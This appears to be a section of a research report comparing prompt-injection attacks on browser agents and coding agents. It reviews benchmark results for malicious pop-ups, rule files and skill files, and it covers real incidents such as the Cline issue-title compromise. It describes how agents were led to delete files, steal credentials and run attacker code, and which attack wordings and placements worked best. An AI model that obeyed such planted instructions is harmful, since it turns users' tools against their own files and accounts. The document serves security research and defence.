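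### Browser agents and agents with full system access

For VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues built copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging app and an email client. Each of the 306 test cases showed a harmful instruction on the page in a pop-up, chat message or email. The instruction was also in the page's code, where agents that read the code could find it. Three language models voted on whether each attack had succeeded.

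Some of the agents could use only a browser. Others could also open files and run commands on the computer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in both forms, which makes it the nearest thing here to a test of one model with and without a command line. These are its attempt-level attack success rates:

| Platform | Browser only | Full system access |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% | 31.7% |
| Booking.com | 98.3% | 36.7% |
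| BBC News | 96.5% | 16.7% |
| Messaging | 16.7% | 46.2% |
| Email | 36.7% | 37.2% |

The browser agent did far worse than the computer-use agent on the three sites with pop-ups, better in the messaging app and about the same in email. Cao and colleagues attribute the computer-use agent's lower rates to protections in Anthropic's computer-use software that the browser software lacked. That doesn't explain why the computer-use agent did worse in the messaging app.

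The test cases also differed, with the browser agent getting 87 that needed only a browser and the other agent getting 219 that involved the computer's files or commands. Because the cases, the harness and the protections all differed, the table can't show what a command line adds to the risk. A proper test would remove the command-line tool from half the runs, keep everything else the same, and use harmful goals that the agent could reach with or without the tool. The evidence on this question is thin, and Sonnet 3.7 is an old model, though researchers repeated the benchmark on newer ones in 2026.

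### Trying to carry out an attack and completing it

A low attack success rate can mean that an agent resisted the attack, or that it tried to carry out the attacker's instructions and failed. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured these outcomes separately. They connected an isolated Linux desktop to copies of three websites: a file-sharing service, a forum and a chat app. In each case the user asked the agent to find instructions online and follow them on the computer, for example to install a software package. The attacker had added a harmful step to those instructions, such as deleting a file, sending it to a stranger or switching off a system service.

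Nine user tasks and 24 harmful goals, with two versions of each, gave 864 cases. The agent started on the page that contained the attack and had three runs at each case. A program checked whether the harm had happened, and a language model judged from the log whether the agent had tried to cause it. The table shows the share of cases in which each happened at least once:

| Agent | Tried | Completed |
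|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, with its normal checks | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Most of the difference came from attempts to steal files. No agent sent a file out through the forum or the file-sharing service, although GPT-4o tried in 88% of the forum cases and 73% of the file-sharing ones. GPT-4o failed because it couldn't complete all the steps, so the 0% success rate doesn't show that it was safe from this attack. When the goal was to delete or alter a file, which can take a single command, GPT-4o completed nearly everything it tried. This is what we would expect if each extra step gives an attack another chance to fail.

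Liao and colleagues then took 50 of the cases in which attacks had worked best and made agents start from the beginning of the task, so that they first had to find the page. The researchers read through every run to see where attacks failed. Their counts for four Claude models give this breakdown:

| Model | Cases | Reached the planted text | Tried to obey | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
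| Sonnet 3.7 | 50 | 35 | 32 | 25 |
| Opus 4 | 50 | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Opus 4.5 | 46 | 44 | 39 | 38 |
| Opus 4.6 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The attack success rate rose from 50% for Sonnet 3.7 to 83% for Opus 4.5 because Opus 4.5 was better at finding the page with the planted text and completing the instructions in it. Once they had reached the text, the two models tried to follow it at similar rates, 91% for Sonnet 3.7 and 89% for Opus 4.5.

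Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 3.7 both completed the attack in 50% of cases. Opus 4.6 found the page every time and recognised the attack in the half of cases where it didn't complete it. When Sonnet 3.7 didn't complete the attack, it was mostly because it got lost or made mistakes, so a more skilled model with the same judgement would complete more attacks.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, saw a similar effect in a shopping agent. Attacks succeeded in 97.2% of runs that started at the planted text and 70.8% of runs that started at the shop's homepage. Judging by the logs, agents that started at the homepage often seem to have failed before they reached the planted text.

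Skill doesn't explain every case in which a newer model does worse. In VPI-Bench, when both models had full system access, attacks on Booking.com succeeded three times as often against Sonnet 3.7 as against Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 3.5 explicitly recognised the attack in 64.4% of cases, and Sonnet 3.7 did so in 16.7%.

Computer use often takes more steps than coding, so a computer-use agent may follow an injected instruction but fail to complete the attack. A test that counts only completed attacks will make such an agent look safer than it is, and its measured risk may rise as it gets better at using the interface.

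### The same instruction as text and as an image

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, tested the effect of images directly, using 191 documents and questions about them. They planted an instruction in each document, then gave it to six models either as text or as images of its pages. Some instructions asked the model to add a line to its answer, and others asked it to replace the answer altogether. These are the shares of responses that obeyed:

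| Model | Add a line, text | Add a line, image | Replace answer, text | Replace answer, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% | 5.0% | 98.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% | 0% | 29.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 47.3% | 30.6% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0% |

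Every model obeyed less often when the instruction was in an image, though Qwen still replaced its answer as instructed most of the time. Difficulty reading the images can't fully explain the drop. Gemini could copy out 91% of the add-a-line instructions from the images when asked to, but followed only 38% of them in the same set of tests. When Liu and colleagues ran Qwen's page images through text-recognition software and gave it the resulting text, errors included, it obeyed 41.8% of the instructions, compared with 1.1% when it saw the images.

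The protection is easy to weaken. Qwen was more likely to obey when the type was larger or the image was sharper. In another version of the test, Liu and colleagues put the instruction on a page of its own and let the attacker try up to eight wordings. When the instruction was to add a line, the gap between how often Qwen obeyed text and how often it obeyed images shrank from 37 percentage points to three, while GPT-5-nano's gap remained.

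*Render Before Reading* (2026) uses the effect as a defence for tool-use agents. The harness converts the text a tool returns into an image, but leaves the user's request and the developer's rules as text. Liu and colleagues report that this reduced attack success on two prompt injection benchmarks, even against adaptive attackers.

Attacks through images aren't always weaker than attacks through text. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared misleading text in the prompt with misleading text shown in a video. On one set of questions, text in the prompt worked best against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but text in the video worked best against Gemini 3.7 Flash. Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the product photo of one pack of cola and changed nothing else on the page. Browser agents then chose that pack 77% of the time,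 up from 10%. The study didn't test those claims in text form.

The document results count against the simplest explanation for the gap, that models follow instructions in images more readily than instructions in text. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers did far better against Haiku 5.5 in computer use than in coding, yet the model followed none of the instructions in Liu and colleagues' page images. It also followed almost none of the text instructions, so this test had little room to show a difference.

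A screen also differs from a picture of a document because it mixes controls with strangers' text. In both the document test and the image defence, the picture contained only outside material and the model's real instructions came as text, so the model could distrust the whole picture. A computer-use agent can't do that with a screen. Screens could therefore still be risky even if images on their own make instructions less persuasive. Testing this would require page images that contain both controls and strangers' text.

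Liu and colleagues also found a reason planted instructions may be harder to remove from images than from text. They prevented the rest of Qwen's input from drawing on the part that contained the instruction. The success rate of text attacks with an instruction to add an extra line fell from 90.6% to zero, but that of image attacks fell only from 53.1% to 46.9%, because the part of the model that processes images had already spread the instruction across its representation of the page. A filter would therefore need to remove a suspicious passage before the model processes the image.

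### Adding text to a screenshot

Several teams have given screen-reading agents extra text about the page, usually an outline of its buttons, fields and wording. These experiments test whether adding text to the screenshot helps the agent, not whether replacing the screenshot with text does.

In the pop-up study, adding text to the screenshots made almost no difference on ordinary desktop tasks. The five models clicked the pop-up in 93.0% of steps with screenshots alone and 92.4% with text as well. But when the pop-up showed a fake virus warning, GPT-4 Turbo clicked it in 90.0% of steps with screenshots alone and 58.3% with text as well. Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that safety training on text had taught the model to avoid such warnings.

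Liao and colleagues found that adding a text outline helped more generally. All seven agents they tested tried to carry out fewer attacks, and six completed fewer. GPT-4o, for example, tried in 79.2% of cases with the outline and 92.5% without it. However, the percentages are consistent with about 215 cases with the outline and about 830 without it, so the cases may have differed too. If the smaller set used the more detailed versions of the user's request, the outline may explain less of the reduction. With those versions, attacks on the computer-use version of Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 38.5% of cases when it had only screenshots, almost the same as the 38.7% measured with the outline.

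In two other comparisons, the format in which agents received the page had little effect on attack success. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked an undefended Qwen3-VL-8B agent. The attacks succeeded in 92.0% of runs when the agent had only screenshots and 89.3% when it also had a list of the page's elements. The planted message was visible only in the screenshot in both cases, so the list couldn't have helped the agent read it. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave browser agents screenshots, page code or a text outline, separately and together, and found very small differences in attack success.

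Korgul and colleagues therefore gave agents only the text outline in their main tests. Although the agents never saw the pages, attacks still succeeded in 25% of runs on average across six models, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

### How closely the planted goal fits the user's task

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, StakeBench, tests browser agents in a working copy of an online shop. Of its 264 cases, 156 plant the attack in content such as product reviews, and the rest put it directly in the user's request. The researchers ran every case three times on each of four combinations of browser agent and model, 3,168 runs in all. The planted attacks succeeded in 41.7% to 68.6% of runs, depending on the combination.

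In a separate experiment, they varied how much the attacker's goal resembled what the user had asked for:

| Planted goal | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a particular product of the kind the user wanted | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Buy a different kind of product | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| Do something other than buy | 5.6% | 27.8% |

Attacks worked more than twice as often when the agent could obey them while appearing to do its job. The last row is harder to interpret because both the harmful action and its fit with the task changed, and the new action may have been more difficult. The attacks that fit the task best may also do less damage, since the user still gets the kind of product they wanted.

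Small wording changes can make a planted message more effective. Korgul and colleagues rewrote at most a fifth of each message to mention the user's task, for example by writing "the meeting details" instead of "the content". The attack success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar site and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food delivery site.

Changing the user's task has a similar effect. In VPI-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to carry out 96.7% of the attacks when the user asked it to reply to emails, but only 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. The published email figure for that model, 56.7%, is the average of the two, so it is far from the rate for either task. In RedTeamCUA, attacks on the computer-use version of Sonnet 3.7 never succeeded when the user only wanted to be told the instructions on the page, but succeeded in 39% to 47% of cases when the user wanted the agent to carry them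 out.

Opus 4.5 did very badly in RedTeamCUA, although with extended thinking it had resisted Anthropic's original computer-use attacker in all 14 scenarios. RedTeamCUA used a simple, fixed style of attack. However, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from a web page, and those instructions included the harmful step, which may help explain the poor result.

An injected instruction can still work when it has little to do with the user's task. On the BBC site in VPI-Bench, the user asked only for a summary of the day's news, yet the browser agents tried to obey the pop-up at least 94.7% of the time. A pop-up may succeed because it appears to block the agent's access to the page.

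The kind of page element also affects whether an injection works. Korgul and colleagues tested the same 35 messages with either a button or a link. The injection succeeded 46% to 66% of the time with the button, depending on the model, and 6% to 9% with the link. These agents read a text outline of the page, so the button's appearance can't have caused the difference.

A fair comparison of coding agents and computer-use agents would have to use attacks that depart equally far from each agent's task. Getting a shopping agent to pick another brand changes its task only slightly, while getting a coding agent to email a private file while fixing a bug changes its task a lot. A test that compared those two attacks would make coding agents look safer whether or not reading screens affected the risk.

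### Differences between harnesses

StakeBench also shows how much the harness can matter when the model and the setting stay the same. These are the success rates of the planted attacks:

| Model | NanoBrowser | BrowserUse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 53.8% |

NanoBrowser was the safer of the two harnesses for GPT-5 but the more dangerous one for Gemini. The gaps between the harnesses were 11 and 15 percentage points, even though both operate a browser. Coding agents and computer-use agents nearly always run in different harnesses, so a gap of that size between them could also come from the harness.

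One of the systems Ding and colleagues studied normally includes a coding agent. They left that agent out of their tests because it never receives screenshots and so couldn't see most of the threats. That was sensible for a study of visual threats, but it removed the comparison between coding and computer-use agents, which would be the most useful one for this report.

RedTeamCUA would be easier to extend to coding agents. The user requests in its tasks involve installing packages and setting up software projects, which coding agents routinely do, and many of its harmful goals can be achieved with a terminal command. Researchers could give a coding agent the same requests on the same computer and let it fetch the forum post as text. They would need to record whether each agent reached the post, tried to follow its instructions and completed the attack. Otherwise, a coding agent that completed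 more attacks because it was better at using commands could be mistaken for one that was more likely to obey the post.

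## Experiments on coding agents, and a browser comparison on the same models

Coding agents are often easy to hijack through files they are meant to follow, such as rule files and skill files, and usually harder to hijack through text they only need to read. This helps explain the results of *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), which tested the same two models as browser agents and as coding agents. No attack succeeded in 140 browser runs, but the most effective kind of malicious skill file succeeded in all 40 runs on one model and 79 of 100 on the other. Saban concludes that safety training has protected these models in the browser but not in coding. That may be true, but the gap could also exist because coding agents are expected to follow skill files.

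### How planted text reaches a coding agent

Attackers can use README files as well as comments, configuration files and proposed changes. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) lists README files among the routes into Claude Code, and *CARI* (2026) reviews attacks through the descriptions of an agent's tools.

The model has different reasons to trust these sources. It reads a code comment while working on the code around it, but it reads a rule file to learn how to work. Skill files are similar to rule files, except that the model opens them only when a task seems to call for it. Until then, the harness gives the model only each skill's name, location and short description, as Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Skill-Inject*. Since a skill file consists of instructions, the model can't detect an attack just by noticing an instruction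 where it expected data.

Malicious files also seem to make up a much larger share of skill files than attacks do of GitHub issues and comments. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. It found 2,281 cases, or one in about 63,000 items, close to the web crawl's one in 78,000. But most came from projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skill files among 98,380, or one in about 630.

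By these figures, a random public skill is about 5,000 times as likely to be malicious as a random GitHub item. The comparison is rough because the GitHub search counted only hidden text, and some malicious skills may cause harm through code.

### Rule files and AIShellJack

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the study of 314 attacks that Maloyan and Namiot cited, was an early large test of this risk. It introduced AIShellJack, a program that attacks coding editors, and tested it on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The attacks were based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. In each test, AIShellJack planted one instruction in a rule file, asked the editor to reorganise a project according to that file, and recorded the commands the editor ran. The editors could run commands without asking the user.

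With Cursor choosing the model automatically, attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. On one project, the researchers also tried two particular models in both editors:

| Editor | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 69.1% | 76.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 52.2% | 41.1% |

Claude was safer than Gemini in Cursor, but Gemini was safer in Copilot. The harness could change which model looked better, as with the shopping agents in StakeBench.

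These high rates partly reflect the set-up. The user had told the editor to follow the rule file, and the planted text presented the command as a compulsory first step. When the researchers weakened that framing in two versions of 20 attacks, one version never succeeded and the other succeeded once. A developer might also run some of the commands anyway, such as listing the computer's environment variables. In Cursor's automatic mode, attacks that explored the system succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for attacks that sent data out.

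The models date from 2025, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later tests of skill files suggest that the underlying problem has persisted.

### Skill files in 2026

Skill-Inject contains 202 pairs of a user task and an attack, spread over 23 skills. Schmotz and colleagues separated instructions that no agent should follow, such as encrypting the user's files for ransom, from instructions that could be legitimate in some workplaces, such as backing up a document to an outside server. These are the success rates for the clearly harmful instructions in single runs:

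| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% |

For the ambiguous instructions, the rates ranged from 41% to 79%. These rates are harder to interpret because an agent that backs up a file as instructed may be doing its job. The researchers therefore also ran the tests with a company policy that forbade the action, which lowered the average rate across three models from 46.8% to 26.1%. The models broke an explicit rule in about a quarter of these runs, which is much clearer evidence of a security failure.

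Attackers can succeed more often by hiding the harmful code. In Skill-Inject, ambiguous attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time when the harmful code was in a separate script and 53.8% when the instruction was in the skill file itself. Many agents ran the script without reading it. *SkillJect* (2026) also hid the harmful code, and it automated the search for wording that would persuade the agent to run it. Its attacks on Claude Code succeeded 80.7% of the time on average across four models, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more resistant than the others.

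Yang and colleagues reported the highest attack success rates. They used language models to turn 471 shell commands into 2,826 harmless-looking skills. Over 5,629 runs, the attacks succeeded about 96% of the time against the coding agent Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time against Qwen Code. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 2% of runs.

Three language models judged those runs, and on Qwen Code they agreed no more often than chance. Yang and colleagues estimate that using a single judge could have misstated the Qwen result by more than 20 percentage points. Their final method agreed well with human labels, but other skill-file studies that use one language model as the judge could have errors of this size.

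### The same instruction in different files

Skill-file attacks usually differ from attacks in code comments in their wording as well as their location. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, separated the two by planting identical text in different files of the same coding projects. They counted only runs in which the agent had read the text. These are the results for GPT-5.4 with five of the seven harmful goals:

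| Location | Reconnaissance | SQL injection | Theft | Bias | File deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| TODO list | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

Averaged over all seven goals, GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a README or TODO list as when it was in a code or data file. This is good evidence that a model gives more weight to text in places where guidance usually appears. The task prompt may have strengthened the effect by telling the agent to look through the project's documentation before starting.

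The attacker's goal mattered at least as much as where the instruction appeared. GPT-5.4 never deleted files, regardless of where it encountered the instruction, but it followed the reconnaissance instruction in 19% of cases even when that instruction was in a code file. A coding benchmark made up mostly of deletion attacks would therefore make this model look very safe.

The success of an attack also depends on what the user asks the agent to do. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put malicious code in copies of 20 real repositories and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, four kinds of task. The code sent out a secret in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, but in only 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the agent and model combinations they tried.

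In this attack, an agent that runs the tests as requested also runs the attacker's code, and the same could happen to a human developer. The attack needs no planted instruction, so it isn't quite prompt injection. It resembles the hidden payment form that Operator triggered by clicking an ordinary-looking button. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

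Real attacks on GitHub worked much less often. Nakibly and Babo tested the 43 they had found on five recent models, and set up each model as the kind of agent that the attacker had targeted. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never followed the injected instructions. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna followed them in eight of the attacks, or 19%. Seven of those eight targeted agents that sort new issues, a job for which developers are likely to choose a small, cheap model.

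The tools were simulated and each model gave only one response, so the test could miss attacks that take several steps. With only 43 attacks, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. Resistance also had a downside, since Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and an attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working would have succeeded in those cases.

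### Saban's browser tests

For the browser half of the comparison, Saban built eight websites, including a bank, a shop and a human resources portal. The agents had to complete tasks such as filling in a leave request. They received both a screenshot and a text outline of each page, so the test can't isolate the effect of reading a screen. Saban wrote 56 attacks by hand, then ten more that imitated techniques from earlier papers. A program checked whether the agent typed, clicked or opened something that only an agent following the attack would.

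Saban reports no successful attacks in 140 runs across Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Four of these runs appear to have contained no attack, which leaves 80 attacks on Sonnet 4.6 and 56 on GPT-5.4. The 95% upper limits on the attack success rate are therefore about 4.5% and 6.4%, respectively.

Saban also excluded a banking task because the balance stored as its correct answer had become outdated. On that task, each model had obeyed a false notice that the task was already complete. The outdated balance could affect whether the agent got credit for the task, but not whether it obeyed the notice. It is therefore fairer to include the task, which gives a result of 2 in 158, still very low.

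The program could detect successful attacks. In single-step tasks, about 6.5% of attacks succeeded against the older models Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, mostly by telling the agent that it had finished and should stop.

### System prompts, an automated attacker and VPI-Bench

Saban next tested whether the agents' resistance came from the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The four versions tested ranged from a warning not to trust anything on the page to an invitation to follow any instructions found there. No attack succeeded in 24 runs on Sonnet 4 or 24 on Sonnet 4.6. An earlier run, before Saban fixed a software bug, had recorded one success with the barest prompt, but the success didn't recur.

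Saban infers that the resistance comes from the model's training. This is plausible for Claude, but the test didn't include GPT-5.4, and its 24 runs were spread over four prompts, or only about six runs per prompt. Zero successes in six runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 46%.

The automated attacker adds little. It attached a string of random word fragments to each of five hand-written attacks, ran the agent, and then changed half of the best string so far. It had up to five tries for each attack, on two tasks and two models, and failed in all 100 runs. A success scored 1 and anything else scored 0, so every string scored the same and the program had no basis for choosing between them. In effect, it tested random variations of attacks that had already failed.

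Saban acknowledges that a better-trained attacker might succeed, and results from Guo and colleagues suggest the same. In their tool-use tests, three standard attack templates never worked against GPT-5.4, but an attacker trained on the older GPT-4o succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 33.3% of 30 cases. The templates failed even when placed in the locations that this attacker had chosen. A model that resists hand-written attacks can therefore still be vulnerable to trained ones.

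The browser result also depended on which hand-written attacks Saban used. VPI-Bench's pop-ups had fooled older Claude browser agents almost every time. In 50 runs on the benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each tried to follow the injected instructions three times. Pop-ups worked in one of 30 runs, while instructions inside emails and chat messages worked in five of 20. If the two kinds were equally effective, messages would do at least this much better by chance about 3% of the time.

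In most of these cases, the agent opened an outside website and a real login page stopped it. Saban counted attempts, so the rates of completed attacks would be lower. But the same two models that resisted nearly everything on Saban's own sites tried to follow a quarter of the attacks in messages. Any protection they gained from training doesn't seem to cover the whole browser.

### The audit of earlier papers

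Saban also checked whether outsiders could reproduce six earlier studies that reported high success rates against computer-use agents. According to Saban, four of the six had tested a model that is no longer available and hadn't released their exact attack text. But in the table of results, only one study clearly fits that description: WASP, a web-agent benchmark. Saban notes that the models in RedTeamCUA were still available.

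The broader complaint is fair, because when researchers describe a technique but don't release the wording, others can test only an imitation. If the imitation fails, the original might still work. This also limits what we can conclude from Saban's own result of 0 in 40 for attacks modelled on earlier papers.

Saban attributes the high rates in those papers largely to attack wording optimised through reinforcement learning. That fits some of the studies, but RedTeamCUA and the pop-up study reported high rates with much simpler attacks. Improvement in the models is at least as good an explanation. Saban cites Anthropic's figures for one browser test, in which the attack success rate fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6.

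### Skill files on the same models

Saban tested coding agents on a separate benchmark called SkillBench. The agent loads a skill file that contains a hidden harmful step, such as copying the project to a server the attacker controls. It then receives an ordinary request, such as to commit and upload recent changes. The agent's commands run in a simulated environment with scripted responses, and a language model judges whether the agent completed the harmful step.

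| Model | Browser attacks | Best skill-file method | All skill-file methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 80 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 56 | 79 of 100 (79%) | 227 of 340 (66.8%) |

(The browser column leaves out the excluded banking task and the runs that appear to have had no attack.)

Saban tried three methods on Sonnet 4.6. One succeeded in all 40 of its runs, so the 33.3% average implies that the other two failed in all 80 of theirs. The successful method buried the harmful step in a long checklist of normal work. One of the failed methods was the most effective on GPT-5.4, where it succeeded 79% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 therefore had a serious weakness to one kind of skill file, but its average is almost no help in predicting how it would respond to another.

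SkillBench includes 54 numbered attack methods, and Saban reports results for three of them on Sonnet 4.6 and six on GPT-5.4. Saban calls these a representative subset without explaining the choice. If they were among the strongest, the averages are too high as estimates for skill-file attacks in general.

Choosing the best method can't explain the whole gap, because even the best browser attack on these tasks never succeeded. But Saban ran most browser attacks only one to three times per model and site, compared with 40 or 100 times for the best skill-file methods. A browser attack that works one time in five could easily have failed in every run.

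The goals and judges also differed. Every skill-file attack tried to steal data, which an agent can do with a command or two, while the browser attacks had many different goals. A program judged the browser runs, and a language model judged the coding runs. Saban relabelled a small sample by hand and agreed with the model at least 90% of the time, so judging errors are unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 100%.

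### Is safety training specific to a setting?

Saban's explanation is that developers have trained models heavily against well-studied browser attacks and much less against malicious skill files. The study includes no information about how either model was trained. Saban also says that the improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 in the browser didn't carry over to coding, but didn't test Sonnet 4.5 on SkillBench. Sonnet 4.6 may have improved there too while remaining vulnerable to one method.

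A more basic objection is that users load a skill file so that the agent will follow it, while they usually just read or use a web page. Saban gives three replies. In both cases, a hostile third party tries to override a user's harmless request. Companies sell both kinds of product, and people take general claims about a model's safety to cover both. If the two settings are very different, that is another reason to report their results separately.

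The replies establish that malicious skill files are a form of prompt injection and that a claim such as "this model resists 99% of attacks" should specify the setting, but they don't establish that training caused the gap. An agent that distrusted every instruction in a skill file couldn't use skills, so it has to decide which instructions are acceptable. An agent filling in a leave request, however, can ignore any notice on the page that asks for something else.

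Other experiments suggest that this difference matters in both settings:

| Setting | Text the agent only needs to read or use | Text the agent should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 obeyed about 6% of instructions in code files | GPT-5.4 obeyed 66.8% of attacks in skill files |
| Browser and computer use | Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 obeyed none of the attacks on Saban's main tasks | Sonnet 3.7 completed 39% to 47% of attacks in RedTeamCUA |

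The RedTeamCUA figure comes from tests in which users asked the agent to carry out a web page's instructions. The figure fell to zero when users only asked what the instructions were. The tests in the table used different models, goals and attack wording, so they don't measure the size of the effect. But they show that an agent can be vulnerable on a web page and resistant in a code file, which is the reverse of Saban's pattern.

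Training may still play a part. In Gray Swan's bug bounty, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 also succeeded more often in coding (3.3%) than in computer use (0.45%), but these results don't support a gap nearly as large as the one between 0% and 100%.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the same harmful checklist in four places: a skill file, a code comment, a web page that the user asks the agent to follow, and a web page that the agent only needs to read. If the model followed the checklist in the skill file and the code comment but on neither web page, Saban's explanation would be much stronger.

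### Why coding rates are low in other tests

Saban's results are consistent with the 0% for Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's coding test and the low rates in Gray Swan's competition. The models were different, and the competition planted its coding attacks in places such as comments and configuration files, where an agent can ignore most requests and still do its job. Developers can also train a model to treat such requests as data, but that wouldn't work for skill files.

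A developer choosing between two older Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, would get a different answer depending on which coding test they used. Shade is an adaptive attacker, yet it succeeded in less than 1% of its attempts against Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The fixed, clearly harmful instructions in Skill-Inject succeeded against the same model in 15.9% of runs. Against Haiku 4.5, a later version of Shade had a success rate of 58%, compared with only 8.5% for Skill-Inject.

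## Flaws and attacks found in deployed products

People have hijacked both coding agents and browser agents in products the public uses. The best-documented coding case ended with someone publishing an unauthorised version of a developer tool, which users downloaded about 4,000 times. The best-documented browser case is a demonstration in which a Reddit comment led an agent to hand over access to its user's account. These cases show how the harm can differ between the two kinds of agent, but not which is easier to hijack.

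### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding tool with about 5 million installs. In December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) posted on the project's GitHub page. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could plant an instruction in an issue's title.

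The software inserted the title directly into the agent's prompt, so the planted text lacked the label that marks a tool result as outside material. When adnanthekhan tried the attack on a copy of the project, the agent installed a package that ran the attacker's code every time. In Anthropic's coding test, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded against the same model without safeguards. The missing label may explain part of the difference, though the attacks also differed.

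The agent couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared a cache of build files with the automated job that published nightly versions of Cline. An attacker who ran code through the agent could put altered files in that cache. When the publishing job later loaded them, the attacker would get the credentials for releasing new versions.

adnanthekhan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, tried several times to reach the company, and went public on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the company removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong credential for npm, a registry from which developers install packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline replaced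 the altered version after about eight hours. By then, users had downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

The damage was small. Cline found no malicious code in the altered version and no theft of user data. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), also considered the impact low, partly because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service.

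This was an attack on real users, but nobody has proved that it began with prompt injection. adnanthekhan found signs that someone had tampered with the shared build files around the start of February, and considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in. The headline about 4,000 machines presents that route as fact and counts each download as a separate machine, although one machine can download a package several times.

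### Instruction files and clean-looking repositories

An attempted attack in October 2026 clearly involved a planted instruction, but it failed. As David (2026) describes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it couldn't determine how the file got there. In the company's tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code.

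The attack used the kind of file that coding agents are supposed to follow, which experiments had already found to be a weak point. It didn't require access to a code repository. If a website can get a user to download such a file, a coding agent that starts work in the folder where it was saved could treat it as instructions. David therefore advises against starting an agent in Downloads or any other folder the user doesn't control.

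Researchers demonstrated several other routes into coding agents in mid-2026:

- Tenet Security showed how attackers could trick coding agents into running arbitrary code, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.
- Mozilla's 0DIN security programme used a clean-looking GitHub repository to attack Claude Code and put the user's credentials at risk, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026).
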